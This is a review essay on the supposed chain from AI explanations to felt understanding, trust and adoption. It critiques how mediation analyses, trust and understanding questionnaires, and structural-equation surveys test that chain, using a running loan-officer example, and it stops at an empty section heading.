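# Perceived understanding as the pathway from AI explanations to trust and adoption

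## The proposed chain from explanation to trust and use

The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops ways to show people how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Much of the work in it assumes that explanations make users feel they understand a system, that this feeling increases their trust in it, and that trust leads them to use the system. These steps came from separate research traditions that meant somewhat different things by "understanding" and "trust", and evidence for one step does little to support the others.

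Suppose a bank's software recommends that a loan officer refuse an application. One version of the officer's screen shows only this recommendation, while another adds a bar chart showing that a short employment history and high existing debt lowered the applicant's score and a clean repayment record raised it. The chart is a feature-attribution explanation, which shows how much each input contributed to the output. It is also a local explanation, because it concerns one decision. A global explanation would describe how the software behaves across all applicants, for instance by ranking the inputs by overall importance.

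The chain predicts that the officer with the chart will report a better grasp of how the software decides, which is felt understanding. Demonstrated understanding is different and requires a test, such as whether the officer can correctly predict the software's recommendation for the next applicant. Feeling better informed, the officer should then trust the software more, where trust is the attitude that the system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Trust should lead to an intention to use the software, which is a stated plan, and eventually to adoption, which is actual uptake or continued use.

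The officer also follows or overrides the software's recommendation on each application. Following it is reliance. Reliance is appropriate when the officer follows correct recommendations and overrides wrong ones. An officer who accepts every recommendation therefore relies on the software heavily, but does so inappropriately whenever it is wrong.

### Intention and use

The final link, from what people think of a system to whether they use it, is the oldest part of the chain. Research on technology acceptance began as an attempt to explain why employees left office software unused. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, proposed two beliefs as the fundamental causes of use. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes that a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is the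 degree to which they believe that using it would take no effort. In two studies with 152 users and four programs, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with the use that people reported and at 0.85 with the use they predicted for themselves. Ease of use correlated with these measures at 0.45 and 0.59, respectively. Davis's regressions also suggested that ease of use may increase use indirectly, by making a program seem more useful.

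These two beliefs became the core of the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), in which they shape the intention to use a system, and that intention shapes use. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), intention and usage correlated at 0.63 at the end of 14 weeks, and usefulness explained more than half of the variance in intentions.

*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared eight prominent models of this sort on data from four organisations over six months and merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). UTAUT has four determinants. Performance expectancy is roughly Davis's usefulness, and effort expectancy is roughly his ease of use. Social influence is the user's sense that people who matter to them want them to use the system. Facilitating conditions are the user's belief that the organisation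 and its equipment will support that use. The merged model explained about 70 percent of the variance in intention, but intention and users' sense of control together explained only 35 to 39 percent of the variance in later use. Acceptance studies of AI usually stop at intention, so on these figures their results apply only partly to adoption.

They also found that, in the older models, beliefs about effort predicted intention just after training but not later, while beliefs about performance remained the strongest predictor throughout. If explanations appeal mostly because they make a system seem less baffling at first, their effect on intention might fade in the same way.

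These models include understanding only in the narrow sense of knowing how to operate the program. One of Davis's questionnaire items for ease of use asks whether interaction with the system would be "clear and understandable". A loan officer could find the software clear in this sense without knowing why it turned an applicant down. The models also allow an alternative to the proposed chain, in which an explanation could raise intention to use the software by making it seem more useful, without involving trust.

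### Trust

Neither model originally included trust. In *Trust and TAM in online shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub added it to TAM because it was hard to justify leaving out when an online vendor, unlike a word processor, can cheat customers. They found that among experienced repeat shoppers, trust in the vendor was as important as usefulness and ease of use.

The concept of trust used here came from the study of organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. They were writing about people and limited the definition to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) adapted the concept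 to machines and defined trust as an attitude instead of a willingness. The loan example uses their definition. They made the change because they drew on a general theory of behaviour in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this theory, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a user can have one without the other and not be inconsistent. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

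Lee and See's advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They wanted trust to match what the automation can do, and called this match calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Trust that falls short of the capabilities is distrust and leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also used the term resolution for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An officer's trust has poor resolution if it is almost as high for software that is right 60 percent of the time as for software that is right 95 percent of the time.

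In this account, people can base trust in automation on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). Understanding is tied to process. Lee and See held that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and if those algorithms seem capable of achieving the operators' goals in the situation at hand. The second condition is easy to overlook, but without it the account would make the much less plausible claim that understanding produces trust whatever the user finds out.

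Part of their argument also conflicts with the chain. They wrote that trust guides reliance when a system's complexity makes a complete understanding impractical, so to that extent trust substitutes for understanding rather than growing out of it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) similarly suggests that people may need trust precisely because explanation is difficult, whereas the literature assumes that explanation comes first and makes trust possible. Both relations could hold, since a user might need some understanding of a system before trusting it at all, and then rely on trust for whatever they still don't understand.

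### Explanation

XAI contributed something that designers can change. A bank can add a chart to its loan officers' screens, even though it cannot adjust their attitudes directly. In 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI to help users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) has nearly the whole chain in one passage: people are slow to adopt systems that they do not understand and trust, and an explanation will probably help by giving them confidence that the system is predictable. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, collected many statements of this kind and named the shared assumption the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of transparency and trust on intelligent system acceptance*,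 then joined the traditions explicitly by adding trust and system transparency to UTAUT in a study of industrial maintenance experts.

The usual argument for these links relies on mental models, which are users' internal pictures of how a system works. As Rehman (2026) describes it in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, explanations give users material to build a mental model, the model lets them anticipate what the system will do, and this makes them less uncertain about relying on it. The idea is older than XAI. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) trace it to Muir's work in 1987, in which trust in automation begins with an accurate mental model that lets an operator understand and predict the system. In the loan office, an officer who has seen fifty charts comes to expect that a short employment history will count against an applicant, and is no longer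 surprised by the next refusal.

Being able to predict a system does not necessarily lead people to trust it. Mayer and colleagues had already pointed out that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that this makes nobody more willing to bring the boss bad news. Similarly, if the officer learns from the charts that the software marks down everyone from certain postcodes, the officer can predict it better but has good reason to trust it less.

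Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust: the user's trust was already as high as it could go, the user could not follow the explanation or use it to judge the system, or the explanation revealed a problem with the system. The chain breaks at understanding only when the user cannot follow the explanation. When the explanation reveals a problem, the user understands it and trust still falls, which is a success if the goal is calibrated trust.

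The XAI literature has had two aims from early on. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues argued that faithful and intelligible explanations help people to trust and use machine learning. The 2016 paper also argued that explanations help people spot predictions they should not trust. Much of the later work kept the first aim and paid less attention to the second.

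In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesized that good and satisfying explanations let users develop a good mental model, which then lets them develop appropriate trust and perform well with the system. They defined satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and they treated this feeling and the quality of the mental model as needing separate measures. Most questionnaire studies test a shorter, less careful version of this chain, which replaces the mental model with the feeling of understanding, and appropriate trust with trust in general. Both substitutions make a study easier to run, since a few rating scales can cover everything, but the argument about prediction and uncertainty was about good mental models and does not automatically apply to the feeling of having one.

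People can feel that they understand how something works better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips quite highly, then lower the rating after trying to write out how the device works. A tidy chart shown with a loan decision could plausibly produce the same misplaced confidence, and Rehman therefore warns that self-reported understanding does not measure demonstrated comprehension.

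### Mediation in numbers

Studies of the chain usually express it as mediation, the claim that one variable affects another by way of a third. Suppose that researchers randomly assign loan officers to a screen with or without the chart, and that the officers then rate their understanding of the software and their trust in it on five-point scales. Write *X* for the chart (1 if the officer saw it, 0 if not), *M* for felt understanding and *Y* for trust. Two regressions describe the chain, with *i*₁ and *i*₂ as constants:

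*M* = *i*₁ + *aX*

*Y* = *i*₂ + *c′X* + *bM*

The coefficient *a* is the difference that the chart makes to felt understanding. Say that the average rating is 3.0 without the chart and 3.5 with it, so *a* = 0.5. The coefficient *b* is the extra trust that goes with one more point of felt understanding among officers who saw the same screen; let it be 0.6. The product *a* × *b* = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 is the indirect effect, the part of the chart's effect on trust that runs through felt understanding. The direct effect, *c′*, is the difference in trust between officers with and without the chart who report the same level of understanding. If it is 0.10, the total effect of the chart on trust is

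*c* = *c′* + *a* × *b* = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40

and felt understanding carries three quarters of it.

The direct effect can also be negative. If the chart reveals the postcode rule, *c′* might be −0.30, which makes the total effect −0.30 + 0.30 = 0. A researcher who looked only at average trust would conclude that the chart did nothing, when in fact two effects had cancelled out. It would also be a mistake to report the positive indirect effect as though the chart had raised trust overall.

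Each added link multiplies the predicted effect by another coefficient. If each point of trust goes with half a point of intention to use, the chart's predicted effect on intention through understanding and trust is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. The product shrinks quickly when the coefficients are small, so a study can find every link and still predict very little change in what people plan to do.

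The experiment randomly assigned officers to see the chart or not, so *a* and *c* measure the chart's effects. It did not randomly assign how well officers felt they understood, so *b* may not measure the effect of felt understanding on trust. Officers who like new software may rate both their understanding and their trust highly, and that alone could produce a *b* of 0.6 and an "indirect effect" of 0.30 even if understanding had no influence on trust. Some surveys estimate the same paths with structural equation models, which are sets of regressions among constructs that are each measured by several questionnaire items. These surveys usually have no random assignment, so *a* is open to the same doubt.

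In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 participants viewed XAI charts with and without an explanatory text from a language model. The text raised felt understanding by 0.35 points (*a*) and trust by 0.26 points (*c*) on five-point scales. The mediation analysis attributes part of the gain in trust to felt understanding, but Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they neither manipulated understanding separately nor measured participants' mental models objectively.

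## How felt understanding and trust are measured

Studies of this pathway measure felt understanding and trust mostly with rating scales. Participants mark how strongly they agree with statements such as "I understand how the software works." Researchers then average the answers to several statements into one score. The wording matters because two scores will correlate if their statements express nearly the same opinion.

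### The questionnaires

In *Measuring Human-Computer Trust* (2000), Madsen and Gregor presented a questionnaire for people who work with intelligent decision aids. They defined trust as how far a user is confident in the aid's recommendations and willing to act on them. They divided it into five components: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. Each component has five items, all listed in the supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2020).

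One understandability item begins "I know what will happen the next time I use the system", and another reads "It is easy to follow what the system does." Users can agree with a third if they know how to use the system to make decisions, even though they "may not know exactly how the system works". A loan officer who has no idea why the software rejects applicants could strongly agree with this item. One of the faith items is "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself." An officer who agrees with it gets a higher trust score, even if the software is usually wrong on those decisions.

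Hoffman and colleagues report high reliability for the scale, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also agree with the others, but it also rises with the number of items. With 25 items, an average correlation of about 0.39 between them gives an alpha of 0.94, so the scale may still measure several loosely related opinions.

Some later researchers measured understanding separately instead of as part of trust. In *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based art recommender*, Cramer and colleagues (2008) had users rate both how well they understood why a program recommended particular artworks and how much they trusted it. Wang and Benbasat, who studied online shopping advisers, separated perceived transparency, roughly whether users find the adviser's reasoning clear, from beliefs about its competence, benevolence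 and integrity.

XAI studies often use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published together with a trust scale. Respondents rate their agreement with eight statements on five-point scales. The first is that, from the explanation, "I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works", and others are that the explanation seems complete or has enough detail. The last is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool, so the satisfaction score includes an opinion about trust. Hoffman and colleagues dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because respondents found it confusing. It was the only one where agreement counted against the explanation, so someone who agrees with everything out of haste or politeness now gets the top score.

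To validate the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each item was essential or useful. They then had eight volunteers use the scale to rate good explanations written by experts and others that the researchers deliberately made sparse and partly false. The good explanations scored higher, but the difference fell short of the usual significance threshold (*p* < 0.08). *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) counts these pilot studies as evidence of validity, whereas Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, write that the scale "has not been psychometrically validated". With only eight raters, the second description seems more accurate. A more demanding test would use explanations that look fine but contain nothing new. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found that users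 rated such explanations just as satisfying as informative ones.

Hoffman and colleagues took most of their trust scale from a questionnaire that Cahour and Forzy had developed for a car's cruise control. One item is "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." Another includes the sentence "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which a well-calibrated user of almost any real system should disagree with. The version in *Features of Explainability* (2022) ends with "I like using the system for decision making", an item from Madsen and Gregor's personal attachment component that is close to a question about intention to use. Hoffman and colleagues argued that the trust scale was reliable because its items resembled those of earlier scales with high reliability. That argument is reasonable when the scales measure the same thing, but similar items are a problem when researchers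 use two questionnaires to measure a cause and its effect.

### Understandability as a part of trust

Madsen and Gregor made perceived understandability a component of trust. In later models, perceived understandability or a similar construct is often a cause of trust. Wanner and colleagues model transparency as an influence on trust, and Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation matters*, model perceived explainability as an influence on both trust and usefulness. Either view is defensible, but if a study measures trust with a scale that includes understandability, a finding that understandability predicts trust is partly circular.

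Write *U* for the understandability score and *R* for the sum of the other four components, so that total trust is *T* = *U* + *R*. Then

Cov(*U*, *T*) = Var(*U*) + Cov(*U*, *R*)

where Var is the variance of a score and Cov the covariance of two scores, which is positive when they rise together. Var(*U*) is positive whenever people differ in how well they feel they understand. Understandability therefore correlates positively with total trust unless it runs so strongly against the other components that it cancels its own variance.

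If the five components of the trust score vary equally and are uncorrelated, how well an officer feels they understand the software doesn't predict whether they find it reliable or competent. Understandability still has a correlation of 1/√5 = 0.45 with total trust, because it is part of the total. If the components instead correlate at 0.5 with one another, understandability correlates at 0.77 with total trust but at 0.63 with the sum of the other four. Only the 0.63 is relevant to whether felt understanding leads to anything else, and a researcher can calculate it by leaving the understandability items out of the trust score.

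Hoffman and colleagues wrote that Madsen and Gregor's scale could be measuring the user's mental model as much as trust. They concluded that researchers need measures of both because the two are causally related. Researchers clearly do need both measures, but a questionnaire that mixes mental models with trust is not evidence that one causes the other.

### Overlapping items

Removing the understandability component still leaves some overlap, because items on different scales can be almost interchangeable, most commonly those about prediction. Muir's four-question trust scale includes one about how far the system's behaviour can "be predicted from moment to moment". In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) treat the feeling of being able to predict a system as a construct distinct from trust, and developed six items for it. The table compares some of these items with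 similar ones from other scales, including a trust scale by Chien and colleagues that uses satellite navigation as its example.

| Item | Scale | What it counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| "I know what will happen the next time I use the system" (opening words) | Madsen and Gregor | Trust (understandability) |
| "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" | Schuff and colleagues | Perceived predictability |
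| "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" | Hoffman and colleagues | Trust |
| "The system analyzes problems consistently" | Madsen and Gregor | Trust (reliability) |
| "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior" | Schuff and colleagues | Perceived predictability |
| "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions" | Madsen and Gregor | Trust (technical competence) |
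| "GPS uses appropriate methods to reach decisions" | Chien and colleagues | Trust (transparency of process) |
| "My interaction with GPS is clearly understandable" | Chien and colleagues | Trust (transparency of process) |
| Interaction is "clear and understandable" | Davis | Ease of use |

The two items about appropriate methods differ only in the name of the product, yet one counts as competence and the other as transparency. Chien and colleagues' trust scale also includes "GPS increases my productivity", which is close to Davis's concept of usefulness. If a study used that scale alongside the Technology Acceptance Model, its trust score would correlate with usefulness and ease of use partly because the items are similarly worded.

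Even well-tested scales have this problem. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, examined the widely used 12-item Trust in Automation Scale in two studies and found it valid and reliable. But one of its original items, "I am familiar with the system", could as easily belong to a scale of felt understanding.

This overlap makes the size of the link from understanding to trust hard to interpret, though the link may still be real, since people may well trust predictable systems more. Schuff and colleagues also used an existing questionnaire called SIPA, which has separate items on transparency, understandability and predictability. Its predictability items correlated with trust at 0.45, against 0.35 for understandability and 0.32 for transparency. They take this as a sign that trust depends more on predictability than on the rest of understanding.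 But we would also expect this pattern if questionnaires on understanding and trust overlap most on predictability.

An officer who strongly agrees with "I understand how the software works" is giving an opinion of their own knowledge. The researchers do not compare that opinion with what the software does, so none of these items tests demonstrated understanding.

### Discriminant validity

When critics object that felt understanding and trust are the same thing, researchers usually respond with a test of discriminant validity, which checks whether two sets of items measure distinguishable constructs.

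The older test, the Fornell-Larcker criterion, uses loadings, which in a standard model are the correlations between each item and the construct it is supposed to measure. The mean of a construct's squared loadings is its average variance extracted (AVE), the share of the items' variance that the construct accounts for. The criterion requires the AVE of both constructs to exceed the square of the correlation between them. Suppose three items on felt understanding have loadings of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, which give an AVE of 0.72, and three trust items have loadings of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, which give 0.64. If felt understanding and trust correlate at 0.70, the square is 0.49 and the pair passes, as it would at any correlation up to 0.80.

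Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt proposed the heterotrait-monotrait ratio in 2015, after simulations in which the older criterion often missed overlapping constructs. It compares correlations across the two questionnaires with correlations inside each:

HTMT = *r*<sub>UT</sub> / √(*r*<sub>UU</sub> × *r*<sub>TT</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>UT</sub> is the average correlation between an understanding item and a trust item, and *r*<sub>UU</sub> and *r*<sub>TT</sub> are the average correlations among the understanding items and among the trust items. If these averages are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.60, the ratio is 0.45 / √0.42 = 0.69. Researchers commonly require a ratio below 0.85, though some accept 0.90. The ratio estimates how strongly felt understanding and trust would correlate if the questionnaires measured them without error, so even the stricter limit of 0.85 allows them to share up to 72 percent of their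 variance.

Passing a discriminant validity test is evidence that the questionnaires for felt understanding and trust are not interchangeable, because respondents answered the two sets of items differently enough to tell them apart. Researchers can also pass the test by deleting the items that overlap most, which is legitimate but changes what the remaining items measure. Passing does not show which construct influences the other, and it does not remove common method variance, the correlation that arises because the same person answered both sets in the same way at the same time.

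A pass also cannot show that anyone understands the system, because both tests use only the questionnaire answers. Loan officers at two banks could fill in the forms identically even if those at the first bank could predict nine in ten of the software's decisions and those at the second did no better than guessing. Every loading and correlation would be the same, so both banks would get the same test results.

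Dividing the correlation between two scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities approximates the heterotrait-monotrait ratio. In Schuff and colleagues' data, this gives 0.558 / √(0.874 × 0.780) = 0.68 for perceived predictability and trust, well below 0.85. For perceived predictability and SIPA it gives 0.99, so those two questionnaires measure almost the same thing. Participants also had to predict what the system would do, and the number they got right correlated with perceived predictability at only 0.05.

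### Checks against comprehension tests

Developers of new scales do not always check them against a comprehension test. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) presents a questionnaire about how well people understand the individual inputs to a model. Its developers followed a ten-step validation procedure but state that the scale relies on self-reported perceptions, not objective comprehension.

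Schuff and colleagues made the comparison, and their scale did better in one setting than in the other. In a first study, 200 people each saw one of five fictional systems that sorted coloured shapes into two classes, with varying numbers of examples and amounts of randomness. The differences between the systems accounted for a quarter of the variance in ratings, so people noticed how predictable a system was. The correlation of 0.05 comes from a second study, in which another 200 people saw a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Participants had no prior understanding of the shapes to rely on, but Schuff and colleagues suspect that in the second study they fell back on their own sense of what a review meant, which created an illusion of explanatory depth.

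They also fitted a non-linear model that held trust and other measures constant. In that model, higher perceived predictability went with moderately more correct predictions, while higher trust went with fewer. Half of the example labels that participants saw were wrong, so anyone who trusted the program to read reviews correctly would tend to mispredict its mistakes. Since perceived predictability and trust tend to rise together, their opposite associations with correct predictions may largely cancel in the simple correlation.

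Ratings on items adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale have also been a poor measure of comprehension. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four such items to 70 job seekers and human-resources employees who had used a dashboard about the fairness of a job-matching algorithm. Participants also took a nine-item test, mostly of open questions, on the dashboard and its fairness metrics. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with their test scores and 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics. Verheyden and colleagues built the test themselves because no validated one existed, and errors in it could have weakened the correlation between ratings and test scores.

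Baer and colleagues used five items from the same scale in a study where participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. Highlighting on each curve marked the part that had supposedly determined its classification. Participants' ratings correlated with how accurately they predicted the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct, and users of a real system usually cannot check whether it is. Some participants predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used, so ratings that correlate with one test of comprehension might not correlate with another.

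## Surveys analysed with structural equation models

People's ratings of their own understanding may correlate with their trust in an AI system and their plans to use it, even if those ratings are a poor guide to what they know. Researchers often use surveys to study this. They ask a few hundred people to rate a system, draw arrows between understanding, trust and other constructs in the order their theory suggests, and fit a structural equation model to estimate the strength of each relationship. They usually cannot tell from the answers whether the arrows point in the right direction.

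### How the estimation works

Rehman and Wanner and colleagues both used partial least squares (PLS), which starts with the items. The software first gives each respondent a score on each construct by averaging their answers to its items. It then increases the weight of items that correlate well with the neighbouring constructs in the diagram, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until the weights stop changing. Finally, it runs an ordinary regression for each construct that has arrows pointing to it. In Rehman's model, trust has two such arrows, from felt understanding and from perceived accuracy, so the regression is

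trust = 0.388 × understanding + 0.492 × accuracy + error

with every score in standard deviations from the average. If two people consider their systems equally accurate but one of them is a standard deviation higher on felt understanding, the equation predicts that this person's trust will be 0.388 standard deviations higher.

Covariance-based methods, the main alternative to PLS, treat a construct as an unobserved cause of the answers to its items and estimate the coefficients that best reproduce the covariances among all the items. This separates the construct from random error in the items, whereas a PLS score still contains some of that error.

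Researchers use bootstrapping to estimate how much the coefficients would vary from sample to sample. Rehman's software drew 342 respondents at random from the original 342, so that some people appeared several times and others not at all, and estimated the model again. It did this 5,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. The method suits indirect effects because they are products of coefficients, which often have a lopsided distribution that a plus-or-minus margin would misrepresent. The interval covers only chance variation in who took part, so it can be very narrow even if the model has the causal direction wrong or a shared bias has inflated every correlation.

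### From perceived explainability to reliance

Rehman recruited AI users in South Korea through universities and professional networks in May and June 2026. Each respondent chose one AI system they had used, such as a chatbot or a recommender, and answered questions about it. Rehman did not record which systems people chose. Only the AI literacy questions were about AI in general. The survey measured eight constructs with three items each.

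"Explainability" in this survey is respondents' rating of how well the system explains itself, so even the first link in the chain is between two opinions. Felt understanding had a coefficient of 0.349 with explainability and 0.297 with perceived transparency. Perceived accuracy predicted trust more strongly (0.492) than felt understanding did (0.388). This fits Lee and See's view that performance is a basis for trust alongside process, although respondents also rated accuracy themselves, without a record of the system's errors.

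Trust predicted "trust calibration" with a coefficient of 0.631, and calibration predicted reliance at 0.600. Multiplying along the whole path gives

0.349 × 0.388 × 0.631 × 0.600 = 0.051

with a confidence interval of 0.032 to 0.075. The interval excludes zero, so Rehman reports a significant serial effect, but it is a very small one. Judging by the published prediction errors, a standard deviation on the reliance items was about 0.9 points. Someone a full standard deviation above average on perceived explainability would therefore report less than a twentieth of a point more reliance along this path, on a scale from 1 to 5. Nor does the path hide a much larger overall relation, since explainability and reliance correlated at only 0.221.

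The calibration score is respondents' own judgement that their trust matches the system's performance and that they can tell when to trust it. Measuring calibration in Lee and See's sense requires evidence about the system, and Rehman had none. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation, including the wrong ones, might sincerely report that their trust matches the software's performance. This officer would score high on trust, calibration and reliance, strengthening the last two coefficients. Rehman acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. The calibration items also include "I rely on the system appropriately", which overlaps with reliance and must account for some of the 0.600.

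Explainability was much more strongly linked to understanding among respondents with higher AI literacy. The coefficient was 0.541 for those one standard deviation above the average and 0.156 for those one standard deviation below it. Perhaps explanations only make sense to people who already know something about AI. But the literacy score is also self-reported and includes an item on confidence in using AI tools, so people who regard themselves as good with AI may be readier to conclude that they understand a system they find explainable.

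The model was much worse at predicting reliance than trust. When Rehman tested it on respondents left out of the estimation, it accounted for about 47 percent of the variance in trust and 10 percent in reliance. Rehman suggests that the model is missing influences such as habit, task demands and workplace norms.

### Trust, usefulness and intention

Most surveys with intention to use as the outcome also measure usefulness or expected performance, so they can show whether trust is the main route from understanding to intention.

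Wanner and colleagues showed respondents a factory scenario in which an intelligent system monitors conveyor belt bearings and, in the extreme case, recommends switching off a belt that looks fine to the employee. Their measure of system transparency is very close to felt understanding, since one of its three items reads "I would understand why this system provided the decision it did." Transparency predicted trust in the system's ability with a coefficient of 0.610 and expected performance with a coefficient of 0.346. Its indirect effect on intention was 0.278, and its direct effect of 0.152 was significant only at the 10 percent level.

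That indirect effect combines many routes. Multiplying the published coefficients along each route gives a total of about 0.13 for those that pass through trust and about 0.17 for those that bypass it, mainly through expected performance. Together these come to slightly more than the published 0.278. General willingness to trust the system had no significant direct effect on intention. Trust therefore played a part, but respondents who felt that they would understand the system also expected it to improve their work, and this expectation mattered at least as much as trust.

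Wanner and colleagues describe their respondents as maintenance experts, but most were close to beginners. They recruited 240 people for the main survey through Prolific, an online panel, and kept 160 after attention checks. Of these, 59 had no experience of industrial maintenance, 31 had less than a year, and only 23 had five years or more. More than half (87) had never worked with an intelligent system. Their answers may describe how people react to a screenshot of an unfamiliar dashboard, but an engineer who has dealt with false alarms for a decade could judge the system quite differently.

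Reading the 0.610 as a benefit of transparent design is also problematic. All respondents saw the same dashboard, which the researchers had selected because ten practitioners rated it the best explained of four. The differences in transparency scores therefore came from the respondents. People who expected to understand the dashboard also expected it to be competent, but the survey did not test whether explaining more or less would change either opinion.

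*Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* (Kleine, Kokje and colleagues, 2023) found a much weaker link between understanding and trust in a survey of 206 psychology students and therapists in training. The participants looked at slides about two tools. One analyses recordings of therapy sessions and gives the therapist feedback on their interviewing technique. The other scores patients' mood from voice samples, which can help decide whom to treat first. Respondents rated their understanding of each tool on a single six-point item.

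For the feedback tool, felt understanding predicted ease of use with a coefficient of 0.45, but its coefficient for trust was only 0.13 and not significant. For the mood tool, the coefficients were 0.57 for ease of use and 0.19 for trust, and both were significant. The link to trust was weak for both tools, and the confidence intervals for the two trust coefficients overlap almost completely, so the results do not show that understanding matters for one tool and not the other. Felt understanding was measured with a single item, and noise in that measure probably reduced the coefficients somewhat, but the same item predicted ease of use well.

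Trust did not significantly predict intention for either tool in the full model, contrary to Kleine and colleagues' preregistered hypothesis. Usefulness and social influence did. Trust alone correlated with intention at 0.66 for the feedback tool and 0.72 for the mood tool, but it correlated just as highly with usefulness, so it explained little more once usefulness was in the regression. Trust may still affect intention through usefulness. If people find a tool useful because they trust it, as Wanner and colleagues assume, holding usefulness constant removes part of the effect of trust.

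Ease of use even had a negative coefficient for the mood tool, at −0.18. Greater understanding was associated with seeing the tool as easier to use, which was in turn associated with less intention to use it, giving a small negative indirect effect of −0.10. Kleine and colleagues suggest that therapists might be sceptical of an easy tool for a decision with serious consequences. The result was exploratory, and ease of use correlated positively with intention before the model held the other opinions constant, so the negative sign might not reappear in another sample.

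*Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* (2025) surveyed 365 adults about generative AI assistants they had used. It measured perceived transparency with items such as "I could see how the assistant arrived at its answers". Perceived transparency was the best predictor of intention, with a total effect of 0.473, but only 0.071 of this ran through trust. Usefulness, usually the dominant predictor in acceptance research, had a coefficient of only 0.093.

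Bilal, Öörni and Mezei (2026), in *Understanding Trust in GenAI*, gave 262 young adults and university students an academic task together with an AI response and a short explanation. In a mediation model with explanation quality alone, the indirect effect on intention through trust was 0.122 and clearly significant. In the full regression, which also included perceived reliability, the coefficient of trust was 0.062 and not significant. Bilal and colleagues conclude that trust transmits the effects of reliability and explanation quality to intention. But trust can transmit little of these effects if it adds almost nothing once both predictors are in the model. The indirect effect may have been significant because the smaller model left out reliability, which correlated with trust at 0.51 and with intention at 0.60.

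The table sets these results side by side. The models contain different predictors, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Survey | Respondents | Felt understanding or similar to trust | Trust to intention | Usefulness or expected performance to intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues | 160 | 0.610 | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.313 |
| Kleine and colleagues, feedback tool | 206 | 0.13 (n.s.) | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.51 |
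| Kleine and colleagues, mood tool | 206 | 0.19 | 0.17 (n.s.) | 0.28 |
| *Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* | 365 | 0.27 (calculated from the indirect effect) | 0.264 | 0.093 |
| Bilal and colleagues | 262 | 0.36 (correlation with explanation quality) | 0.062 (n.s.) | not in the model |

n.s. = not significant at the 5 percent level.

Surveys that measure outcomes closer to adoption suggest that trust matters, but less than perceived benefits. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey on using language models for emotional support, perceived benefits predicted use more strongly (0.476) than trust did (0.348). *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) used ordinary regressions on answers from 1,254 students, faculty and administrative staff. Intensity of AI use was more strongly related to perceived usefulness (0.322) and users' own competence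 (0.268) than to trust (0.106).

Perceptions other than understanding can also link explanations to trust. *Public Adoption of ADM Systems*, a survey of 2,612 Dutch citizens about algorithmic decision-making, uses a model in which concern about transparency affects trust through perceived fairness, accountability and privacy. A loan officer might well trust the software more because its charts make it look fair. If a survey does not measure perceived fairness, and people who feel they understand the software also consider it fair, the coefficient for understanding will include some of the effect of fairness.

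### Why the order remains open

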